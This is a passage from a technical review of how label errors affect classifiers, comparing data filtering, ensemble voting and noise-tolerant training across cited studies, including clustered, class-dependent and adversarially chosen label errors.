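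Their 2013 study supports the same conclusion for data with only natural noise. Smith and Martinez tried each of the nine learners as a filter, and filters that removed an example when 50, 70 or 90 percent of the nine misclassified it. They also built a filter by repeatedly adding the learner that most improved accuracy on validation data, stopping when none did. Filtering with several learners usually gave the greatest improvement, but the voting ensemble without filtering was significantly more accurate, except on data sets that seemed to contain a lot of noise. Training the ensemble on filtered data significantly lowered its accuracy.

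The vote did better than filtering even though the comparison slightly favoured filtering. For the filters that combined several learners, Smith and Martinez reported whichever of three removal thresholds gave the highest cross-validated accuracy on each data set. Picking the best result after the fact tends to make a method look better than it is.

Brodley and Friedl concluded the opposite in 1999, that a vote could not replace filtering, but under different conditions. Smith and Martinez point out that the 1999 experiments used three learning algorithms on five data sets with injected noise. One of the three was 1-nearest-neighbour, the same learner that weakened a three-learner vote in the comparison by Sáez, Galar and colleagues.

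The 2014 figures make both conclusions plausible. The vote of three in the table was more accurate than the filtered forest up to 10 percent noise, but it was one point behind at 20 percent and five points behind at 40. Filtering did not help a vote of nine until noise reached 30 percent. Filtering starts to help at a higher noise rate when the voters tolerate noise better.

### Retraining image networks on cleaned labels

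Recent experiments on image networks show larger gains from cleaning. Li and colleagues trained two networks on 11 sets of noisy labels, for 80 epochs on one set and 40 on the others. By then the networks had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. They then ran the label-swap audit on each trained network, removed the examples the audit flagged, and trained again with the same settings and random seed. They repeated this five times for each of the 22 combinations of network and label set.

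Test accuracy rose in all 22 combinations, by 11.5 points on average. As a control, Li and colleagues removed the same number of examples at random, which changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. The improvement therefore came from removing these particular examples rather than from training on a smaller set. The table gives results for one of the networks, a vision transformer.

| Labels | Share wrong | All examples | Flagged by audit removed | Same number removed at random | Flagged by confident learning removed |
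|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one annotator per image | 5% | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, human | 9% | 94.6 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, human | 40% | 72.1 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 90.6 | 98.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 60% | 48.1 | 94.7 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 40% | 68.9 | 75.7 | 68.9 | 78.9 |
| Food photographs, labels from the web | 18% | 80.3 | 82.2 | 79.9 | 82.3 |

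On clean labels, the audit removed at most 1.2 percent of the examples, and retraining changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points. The audit was much safer than the filters that lowered every learner's accuracy in the 2014 study. Like the careful filter in the opening calculation, it removes few correct labels, so it does little harm when there is nothing to clean.

Averaged over the 11 label sets, the audit raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 77.3 to 90.2 percent, and confident learning raised it to 90.3 percent. Removing the examples with the highest loss, which is a poor guide to wrong labels once the model has memorised them, raised it to 85.8 percent.

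Confident learning did better than the audit on all the human label sets, although a smaller share of the examples it removed were mislabelled. On CIFAR-100N, it removed 34 percent of the training set, and about 18 percent of the remaining labels were wrong. The audit removed 21 percent, and about 26 percent of the remaining labels were wrong. Confident learning also discarded about 9 percent of the correctly labelled examples, compared with less than 2 percent for the audit. Because the data had so many errors, removing more of them was worth losing more correct examples.

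These experiments show that cleaning helps a network that has memorised wrong labels. Li and colleagues deliberately trained well past the point of highest test accuracy and did not compare cleaning with early stopping, so their results do not show that cleaning works better than built-in tolerance.

Their own measurements suggest that early stopping would have recovered much of the lost accuracy when errors were random. After two epochs on the labels with about 60 percent random errors, the vision transformer disagreed with 61.0 percent of the labels in a sample where 58.4 percent were wrong, so it agreed with 39.0 percent. If it had memorised almost none of the wrong labels by then, nearly all of that agreement was with the 41.6 percent that were right, which makes it about 93 percent accurate on those images. The cleaned and retrained network was 94.7 percent accurate on test images. For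 20 percent random errors, the same calculation gives about 98 percent after two epochs, compared with 98.1 percent after cleaning and retraining.

The estimates come from training images, so accuracy on new images may have been a little lower. Both networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which let them recognise the main patterns within two epochs. A network that starts from random weights takes longer to learn these patterns and may memorise some errors along the way. Even so, most of the 47 points gained at 60 percent noise probably come from comparing against a baseline with almost no protection from wrong labels.

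### Removing examples during training

A network can also drop suspect examples while it trains, which is a form of built-in tolerance. Du (2025), in *Step-E*, compared a gradual version of this with a single round of removal. Step-E works as follows:

1. Train on all the examples for ten epochs.
2. At the start of each later epoch, compute the loss of every training example and rank the examples by it.
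3. Train for that epoch on the examples with the lowest losses, leaving out the rest.
4. Increase the share left out in a straight line, from zero after the tenth epoch to a chosen maximum at the sixtieth.

The one-shot alternative removes the maximum share immediately after the tenth epoch and trains on the remaining examples until the end. Du tested both on CIFAR-100N, where about 40 percent of the human labels are wrong, using a network that had not trained on other images. The results are averaged over three runs.

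| Method | Test accuracy | Additional time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on noisy labels | 43.3% | – |
| One-shot removal | 43.9% | 21% |
| Step-E | 50.4% | 38% |
| Standard training on correct labels | 60.5% | – |

After ten epochs, the network has not trained enough to distinguish wrong labels from correctly labelled images that are hard to classify. One-shot removal permanently discards about 45 percent of the examples at that point, including many with correct labels. Step-E removes only the most suspicious examples at first. It ranks all the examples again at each epoch, so it can bring back an example it removed early if the network later learns to predict its label.

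Du concludes that cleaning works better as part of training than as a separate step, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that removing examples gradually works better than removing many early based on one poor ranking. The one-shot method's detector was much weaker than those in the separate cleaning methods Li and colleagues used. On the same CIFAR-100N labels, their vision transformer gained 6.8 points from the audit and 10.0 from confident learning.

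The two experiments used very different networks, so a more informative comparison is how much of the gap between training on noisy labels and training on correct ones each method closed. Step-E closed about 41 percent of it, confident learning 46 percent, the audit 31 percent and one-shot removal 3 percent. On this rough comparison, removing examples during training works about as well as cleaning the data separately, if the detector is good.

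Step-E's maximum share also depended on correct labels, which are not usually available. Du used the correct labels that come with CIFAR-100N to calculate the noise rate, then set the maximum five percentage points above it. One-shot removal used the same maximum, so this does not bias the comparison, but both methods could do worse with a poor estimate of the noise rate. On CIFAR-10N labels with about 9 percent errors, Step-E raised accuracy from 83.9 to 85.3 percent in a single run, close to the 85.9 percent the network reached with correct labels.

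### A large table that cleaning did not improve

An experiment on tabular data, with far more examples than any of the 54 data sets, found no benefit from cleaning. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, studied records of 870,514 apps from Google's app store. The label was "removed" if an app had disappeared between two observations and "stable" if it had not. The aim is to predict which apps break the store's rules, but some labels are wrong for this purpose because some developers withdraw harmless apps themselves and some apps that break the rules have not been caught yet.

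Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used three detectors. An isolation forest flags apps that take unusually few random splits to separate from others with the same label. A neighbour filter applies the nearest-neighbour editing rule with five neighbours. The third detector flags an app if logistic regression, trained on other apps, predicts the other label. They removed the flagged apps from the training set, trained an ensemble of boosted trees on the rest, and tested it on apps they had not cleaned.

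| Apps removed from training | Number removed | AUC | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 | 0.7326 |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 | 0.7322 |
| Isolation forest | 30,430 | 0.7882 | 0.7316 |
| Neighbour filter | 162,690 | 0.7852 | 0.7365 |
| Logistic regression | 185,451 | 0.7681 | 0.7375 |
| Flagged by at least one detector | 275,254 | 0.7690 | 0.7387 |

No removal improved the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks apps by risk. Changing the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged did not help either. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. They also did not test removing examples at random for comparison, but more than 300,000 examples remained in every case, so a smaller training set alone is unlikely to explain the larger drops.

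They give three reasons for the result. The apps that all three detectors flagged make up less than 1 percent of the data, too few to change the model much even if every label was wrong. The larger flagged groups contain many difficult cases that the model needs to place the boundary between the classes. The test labels come from the same two observations as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors. A model that predicts rule-breaking better could therefore score lower for disagreeing with wrong test labels.

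A filter can also destroy information about probabilities, which would explain why the AUC fell while the F-measure rose slightly. Suppose 90 percent of the apps in one group are removed and 60 percent of those in another. A filter that discards every app whose label differs from the majority of its group leaves only removed apps in both groups. A model trained on the remaining apps can no longer learn that the first group is riskier, so its ranking gets worse. Its yes-or-no predictions stay the same, because it predicts removal for both groups with or without the filter.

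When the features only partly determine the outcome, a detector that looks for contradictions between features and labels cannot distinguish an unexpected outcome from a labelling error. For example, an app that is unexpectedly removed may still be labelled correctly. The neighbour filter and logistic regression each flagged more than a quarter of the apps, probably more because removal is hard to predict than because many labels are wrong.

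Dobles Montalvan and colleagues present evidence that some flagged labels are wrong. A model trained only on apps that all three detectors flagged had an AUC of 0.25 on the test set, so it ranked most pairs of apps the wrong way round. However, two of the three detectors select apps whose labels contradict their features, and a model trained on such apps will tend to learn the reverse of the usual pattern even if the labels are right.

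A comparison with two malware-scanning tools is more convincing. Apps flagged by all three detectors were only 0.43 times as common among removed apps that the tools confirmed as malicious under the strictest criterion as among removed apps in general. The detectors may therefore help choose which apps a person should check, even though removing the flagged apps did not improve the model.

### Predicting whether cleaning will help

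Before cleaning a data set, it would help to know whether it is more like the Google Play records or the noisy image labels. In *Predicting Noise Filtering Efficacy with Data Complexity Measures for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2013) tried to predict when filtering helps nearest-neighbour classifiers. Smith and Martinez report that the study confirmed that filtering can do harm and found some correlation between a data set's properties and the benefit of filtering it. This correlation may not hold for forests or networks, which lose accuracy to wrong labels in different ways.

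An estimate of the noise rate would help, but such estimates can mislead when the classes are hard to learn. Li and colleagues estimated the rate as the share of examples that their audit flagged. After two epochs of training, the estimate was within 1.7 percentage points of the true rate on every CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N label set, from zero to 58 percent noise. On clean CIFAR-100 labels it was 9 or 10 percent, because the networks had not yet learned all the classes. On the food photographs it was 33 to 36 percent, although only 19 percent of the sampled labels were wrong. Someone who relied on these last two estimates would clean the CIFAR-100 data needlessly and remove far too many food photographs.

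The most direct way to decide whether to clean is to train with and without cleaning and compare the results on validation data. As with early stopping, random errors in the validation labels make this comparison less reliable but do not favour either version. Suppose there are two classes, 20 percent of the validation labels are wrong, and the two versions disagree on 10 percent of cases. If the cleaned version is right on 60 percent of those, it is two percentage points more accurate. With 1,000 validation examples, the cleaned version will still score lower about 10 percent of the time. With 200, it will score lower 22 percent of the time and tie another 15 percent.

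Most of the 54 data sets in the 2014 study have about 1,000 examples or fewer, so setting aside enough for a reliable comparison would leave few for training. Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently, but it multiplies the computation for a filter that already trains 90 models. For data sets of this size, a vote of dissimilar learners is a sensible default because it needs no estimate of the noise rate and was more accurate on average at every noise level tested.

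For larger data sets, or when a single model has to make the predictions, the choice depends on several conditions at once.

| Condition | Cleaning is more likely to help | Built-in tolerance is more likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rate | At least 10 percent of labels are wrong, mostly at random | Only a few percent are wrong |
| Filter quality | Dissimilar learners vote, or a detector has proved precise on similar data | The only available filter is nearest-neighbour editing or the learner itself |
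| Learner | A forest of fully grown trees, or a network that has memorised its labels | A network that stops early, or a vote of many dissimilar learners at up to 20 percent noise |
| Data size | There are many examples of each pattern, so losing some costs little | Data are scarce, or important groups have only a few examples |
| Cost | Training time is cheap and predictions must be fast | Training time is limited and slower predictions are acceptable |

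## When label errors are not random

Most of the experiments described so far added random label errors, which are easy to reproduce at any error rate. Random errors are also unusually easy for a model to overcome, because they are scattered among correct labels. Real errors often cluster in similar examples. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat.

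### The same noise rate, scattered and clustered

Suppose a learner in a two-class problem predicts the majority label in each neighbourhood of 25 training examples. The true labels within each neighbourhood all agree, but 20 percent of the labels overall are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, a neighbourhood has five wrong labels on average, and the vote fails only if there are at least 13. If the errors instead fill one neighbourhood in five, the vote fails in all of those neighbourhoods.

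| Neighbourhoods containing errors | Share of wrong labels there | Cases misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 0.04% |
| Half | 40% | 7.7% |
| A third | 60% | 28.2% |
| A fifth | 100% | 20% |

A given number of label errors does more damage overall when the errors make up 60 percent of each neighbourhood they affect than when they make up all of it. At 60 percent, wrong labels still outnumber correct ones in most votes, and the errors cover more neighbourhoods.

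Whether a cluster of wrong labels misleads a learner depends on how many labels the learner averages over. Ten wrong labels close together can be the majority when it averages over five labels but a minority when it averages over 25. Large leaves, pruning and more voters therefore help only if the cluster is smaller than the group of labels being averaged. More data does not help if the cause of the errors persists, for example if new pictures of poodles are also labelled "cat".

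### Concentrated errors in image data

Drory and colleagues tested this idea on nearest-neighbour classifiers and convolutional networks. They created concentrated errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a network on the correct labels, and describe each training image by the 256 outputs of the network's second-to-last layer.
2. Within each class, divide the images into k clusters with similar descriptions.
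3. Choose one cluster per class and give all its images the same wrong label.

The number of clusters set the noise rate, from about 10 percent with ten clusters to about 50 percent with two. Drory and colleagues then trained new networks with early stopping and measured their accuracy on clean test labels.

With 20 percent of labels wrong, a network reached almost 100 percent accuracy on MNIST when the errors were scattered, but only about 80 percent when they were concentrated. The neighbourhood calculation predicts this difference, because a test image near a mislabelled cluster gets that cluster's label.

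The networks' output probabilities also resembled the proportions of each label among similar training images. A network therefore tends to make mistakes where the most common label among similar images is wrong. Early stopping helps little, probably because the network learns a wrong label early in training when a whole cluster of images shares it.

Scattered errors are harder to resist when the mislabeled examples of a class all get the same wrong label. When Drory and colleagues replaced labels with random draws from all ten classes, accuracy fell noticeably only as the share of labels replaced approached 90 percent. At 90 percent, 19 percent of the labels in a class are still correct, while each wrong label accounts for only 9 percent. When each class had only one possible wrong label, accuracy held up only until about 50 percent of labels were replaced, where the wrong label becomes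 as common as the correct one.

The concentrated condition is an extreme case. Every label in the chosen clusters was wrong, and the clusters were defined by a network's own features, so a network can easily separate them. Drory and colleagues did not test forests or rule learners, which might separate the same clusters less cleanly.

### Errors that depend on the class

Class-dependent noise changes where a learner places the boundary between classes. Suppose 40 percent of class A examples are labelled B, and all the class B examples are labelled correctly. In a region where 70 percent of the examples belong to A, only 42 percent are labelled A, so the majority label is B. Class A keeps its majority only where its true share exceeds about 83 percent. Regions with a higher true share of A still have a higher share of A labels, so a different threshold could correct the predictions if someone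 knew the error rates.

In *Label Noise Detection under the Noise at Random Model with Ensemble Filters*, Moura, Prudêncio and Cavalcanti (2021) found that filters have a similar problem. They cleaned 20 two-class data sets with a consensus filter, then removed examples to give class ratios of 50:50, 30:70 and 20:80. They trained ten dissimilar algorithms on 70 percent of each data set, injected errors into the other 30 percent, and flagged an example if enough of the ten misclassified it. They tested three ways of distributing the errors, with nine tenths in the smaller class, nine tenths in the larger class, or half in each. Each result averages 100 repetitions.

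How the errors were split between the classes made a significant difference in only 18 percent of the comparisons when the classes were balanced, but in 88 percent when the class ratio was 20:80. Error detection was worst when most errors were in the smaller class. On one data set with 20 percent noise, moving from balanced classes to 20:80 lowered the detection F-measure by 36 points when most errors were in the smaller class, and raised it by 21 points when most were in the larger one.

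The best voting threshold also depended on the class balance and on which class had most of the errors. With 15 percent noise, mostly in the smaller class of a diabetes data set, the best threshold for detecting errors was eight votes out of ten when the classes were balanced, six when the class ratio was 30:70, and four when it was 20:80. When most errors were in the larger class, higher thresholds worked better as the imbalance grew. A majority vote was close to the best threshold only when the errors were evenly split between the classes.

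A likely reason is that algorithms trained on unbalanced data tend to predict the larger class. When an example of the smaller class is mislabeled as the larger, few of them predict a different class from the label, so a high threshold misses the error. They contradict labels of the smaller class much more often, even correct ones, so a low threshold discards good examples. A single threshold for both classes therefore works poorly when the classes are unequal in size.

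These results probably overstate how well the filters work, because the voters learned from cleaned data. In a data set of 1,000 examples split 20:80 between two classes, with 15 percent of the labels wrong and nine tenths of the errors in the smaller class, 135 of that class's 200 examples have the wrong label. Voters trained on such labels would mostly learn to predict the larger class. Moura and colleagues also measured only how well the filters detected wrong labels, not the accuracy of a classifier trained on the filtered data.

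The type of noise can also change which detector works best. In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026), confident learning had lower recall than the other detectors in 23 of 24 comparisons. It outperformed them only when noise was high and the errors favoured particular classes.

### Feature-dependent and real errors in medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten robust training methods with plain cross-entropy on seven data sets, four with injected label errors and three with natural ones.

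To create the feature-dependent errors, they trained a network on clean labels and used its predictions to choose each wrong label, so a mislabelled image usually received the label of a class it resembled. But they drew each image's chance of being mislabelled at random around the chosen rate, so hard images were no more likely to be mislabelled than easy ones. Human errors would probably be more concentrated in the hard images.

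The natural errors came from three datasets. In DRTiD, community health workers graded photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, and an expert consensus supplied the correct grades. Kaggle DR+ contains similar photographs. In CheXpert, a program extracted the labels of chest X-rays from written reports, and eight radiologists labelled the test set.

The table gives test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels, since a user without clean labels would choose the epoch this way. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss term that swaps the roles of label and prediction. VolMinNet estimates how often examples of each true class receive each label. DivideMix separates examples by their loss and replaces the suspect labels with the network's predictions.

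| Training method | Tissue slides, 50% random | Tissue slides, 50% feature-dependent | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 93.0 | 76.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 34.3 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 94.3 | 90.4 | 55.1 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| VolMinNet | 92.8 | 72.2 | 47.7 | 57.4 | 39.4 |
| Co-teaching | 87.7 | 89.6 | 36.9 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| DivideMix | 90.2 | 88.4 | 52.7 | 67.4 | 33.6 |

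On the tissue slides, early stopping was enough to make plain training work well under random noise, but not under feature-dependent noise. The choice of epoch was not to blame. Even at its best epoch on the clean test set, plain training reached only 76.6 percent with feature-dependent errors. When about half the images of a class are mislabelled and most of those errors go to one similar class, the right and wrong labels are nearly tied, and the network learns the confusion from the start. (The random draw may have included the true class, which would make its effective rate about 44 percent. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 17 points.)

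Co-teaching worked well with the feature-dependent errors on the tissue slides, but on DRTiD it was 22 points less accurate than plain training. None of the ten methods beat plain training on DRTiD. Two methods beat it on Kaggle DR+, both by less than half a point, and six beat it on CheXpert.

These comparisons depend on stopping at a good epoch. Over the last five epochs on DRTiD, plain training averaged only 46.4 percent and symmetric cross-entropy 56.0 percent, so a robust loss still helped when training ran too long.

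The data sets with natural errors also have unequal classes, and DRTiD has only 1,600 training images, so they differ in more than the type of error. Ma and colleagues tested imbalance separately by shrinking classes in the tissue data until the largest was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20 percent feature-dependent noise, Co-teaching and DivideMix still beat plain training overall, but Co-teaching was less accurate than plain training on the rare classes.

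Co-teaching trains on examples with small losses, but on the skin-lesion data with 20 percent feature-dependent noise, it was less accurate than plain training (74.0 versus 80.6 percent). It discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both. It also admitted many wrong labels, including those on images from the largest class.

Suppose a network gives the correct label of a rare lesion a probability of 5 percent, so the loss is 3.0. A common lesion has been mislabeled as a class it resembles, and the network gives that wrong label a probability of 30 percent, so the loss is 1.2. Small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest losses, keeps the wrong label and drops the right one. The network then trains on fewer examples of the rare class, and the losses for that class's correct labels stay high.

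Ma and colleagues tried to correct this in DISC, a related method, by adding label smoothing, another loss term and a separate confidence threshold for each class. Accuracy on DRTiD rose from 44.3 to 58.2 percent, still slightly below the accuracy of plain training.

Islam and colleagues also found that the noise rate alone does not predict how well such methods work. Co-teaching and DivideMix failed on some of the study's 90 sets of degraded images and census records, but the same kinds of failure did not appear at comparable noise rates when unreliable raters caused the errors.

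### Labels that an adversary chooses

Diochnos separates two situations in which an adversary controls some labels. In malicious classification noise, chance determines which examples the adversary may mislabel, and the adversary decides whether to mislabel each one. In poisoning, the adversary also chooses the examples, up to a fixed limit.

In the first situation, a learner that picks the hypothesis disagreeing with the fewest labels needs no more examples than the number that guarantees the same accuracy under random noise. This holds when there are two classes, a finite set of hypotheses includes the true classifier, and the adversary gets an opportunity to change the label on less than half of the examples.

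To see why, start with a sample in which the adversary uses every opportunity to make a label wrong, as in random noise. The adversary can change this sample only by leaving some of those labels correct. Each label left correct removes one disagreement for the true classifier and at most one for any rival, so the true classifier's lead cannot shrink. The result also covers chance errors that depend on the features, provided the error rate stays below a known limit under one half for every kind of example. It is consistent with the earlier case in which uneven noise made a learner choose the worse of two hypotheses, because neither was the true classifier.

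An adversary who can choose which examples to mislabel has much more power. Thirteen wrong labels are enough to win the vote in a neighbourhood of 25, so an adversary who can change 20 percent of all labels can cause an error rate of 38 percent by controlling that share of the neighbourhoods. The same number of random errors causes an error rate of 0.04 percent. Diochnos proves a similar result for classifiers that depend only on how many yes-or-no features are "yes". With enough features and examples, changing slightly more than 5 percent of the labels can force an error of at least 10 percent.

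An adversary who can replace whole examples, including their features, can do more harm than one who can change only the labels, even if the examples to be replaced are chosen at random. If the replacement rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε on every distribution of data. For example, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 10 percent if 9.1 percent of the examples are replaced. The adversary can use the replacements to add wrongly labeled copies of a rare kind of example until both labels are equally common for it, and more data of the same kind does not reveal which label is right.

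A robustness score based on random label noise is an average over many random draws, nearly all of which scatter the errors across the data. An adversary needs only one harmful arrangement of errors, which may never occur in those draws. Average accuracy can also hide a targeted attack, because thirteen changed labels can reverse the predictions in one neighbourhood while barely changing accuracy on a test set of thousands of cases.

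### Using random-noise rankings for natural noise

A ranking of learners obtained with random noise predicts how they compare on errors that are scattered in much the same way, such as typing slips. The comparison should use a realistic effective noise rate, because the large reversals that Smith and Martinez found at 40 percent noise are weak evidence about a data set with a few percent of slips.

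The 2014 comparison used only random noise, so its ranking is a poor guide to patterned errors. For example, bagged C4.5 was no longer more robust than a single tree when the errors moved examples from the largest class to the second largest. It is unknown whether perceptrons and forests would still lose more than C4.5 or RIPPER under clustered errors. A coarse learner could ignore a small mislabelled cluster that a forest would learn, but a large cluster could mislead both.

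Rankings of filters are even less likely to carry over, because detectors miss many errors between similar classes. Forests gained most from the diverse filter at 40 percent random noise, but filtering helped them least in Smith and Martinez's 2013 study, which used data without injected errors. Filtering also did not improve the ranking of apps in the Google Play records.

Tests with several kinds of error are more informative than tests with one. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* tests its losses on random, class-dependent, feature-dependent and human errors. The review *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024) calls injecting feature-dependent errors arguably the most compelling way to simulate label noise, but found that researchers rarely do it. The review also recommends testing on data with verified labels whenever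 possible.

Someone with a particular data set can also check how its errors are distributed. Moura and colleagues suggest having an expert inspect a sample to estimate the error rate in each class. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, 300 randomly chosen examples from each true class give each estimate a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a class with 10 percent errors from one with 20 percent. Checking the nearest neighbours of each mislabelled example would then show whether the errors are isolated or clustered.
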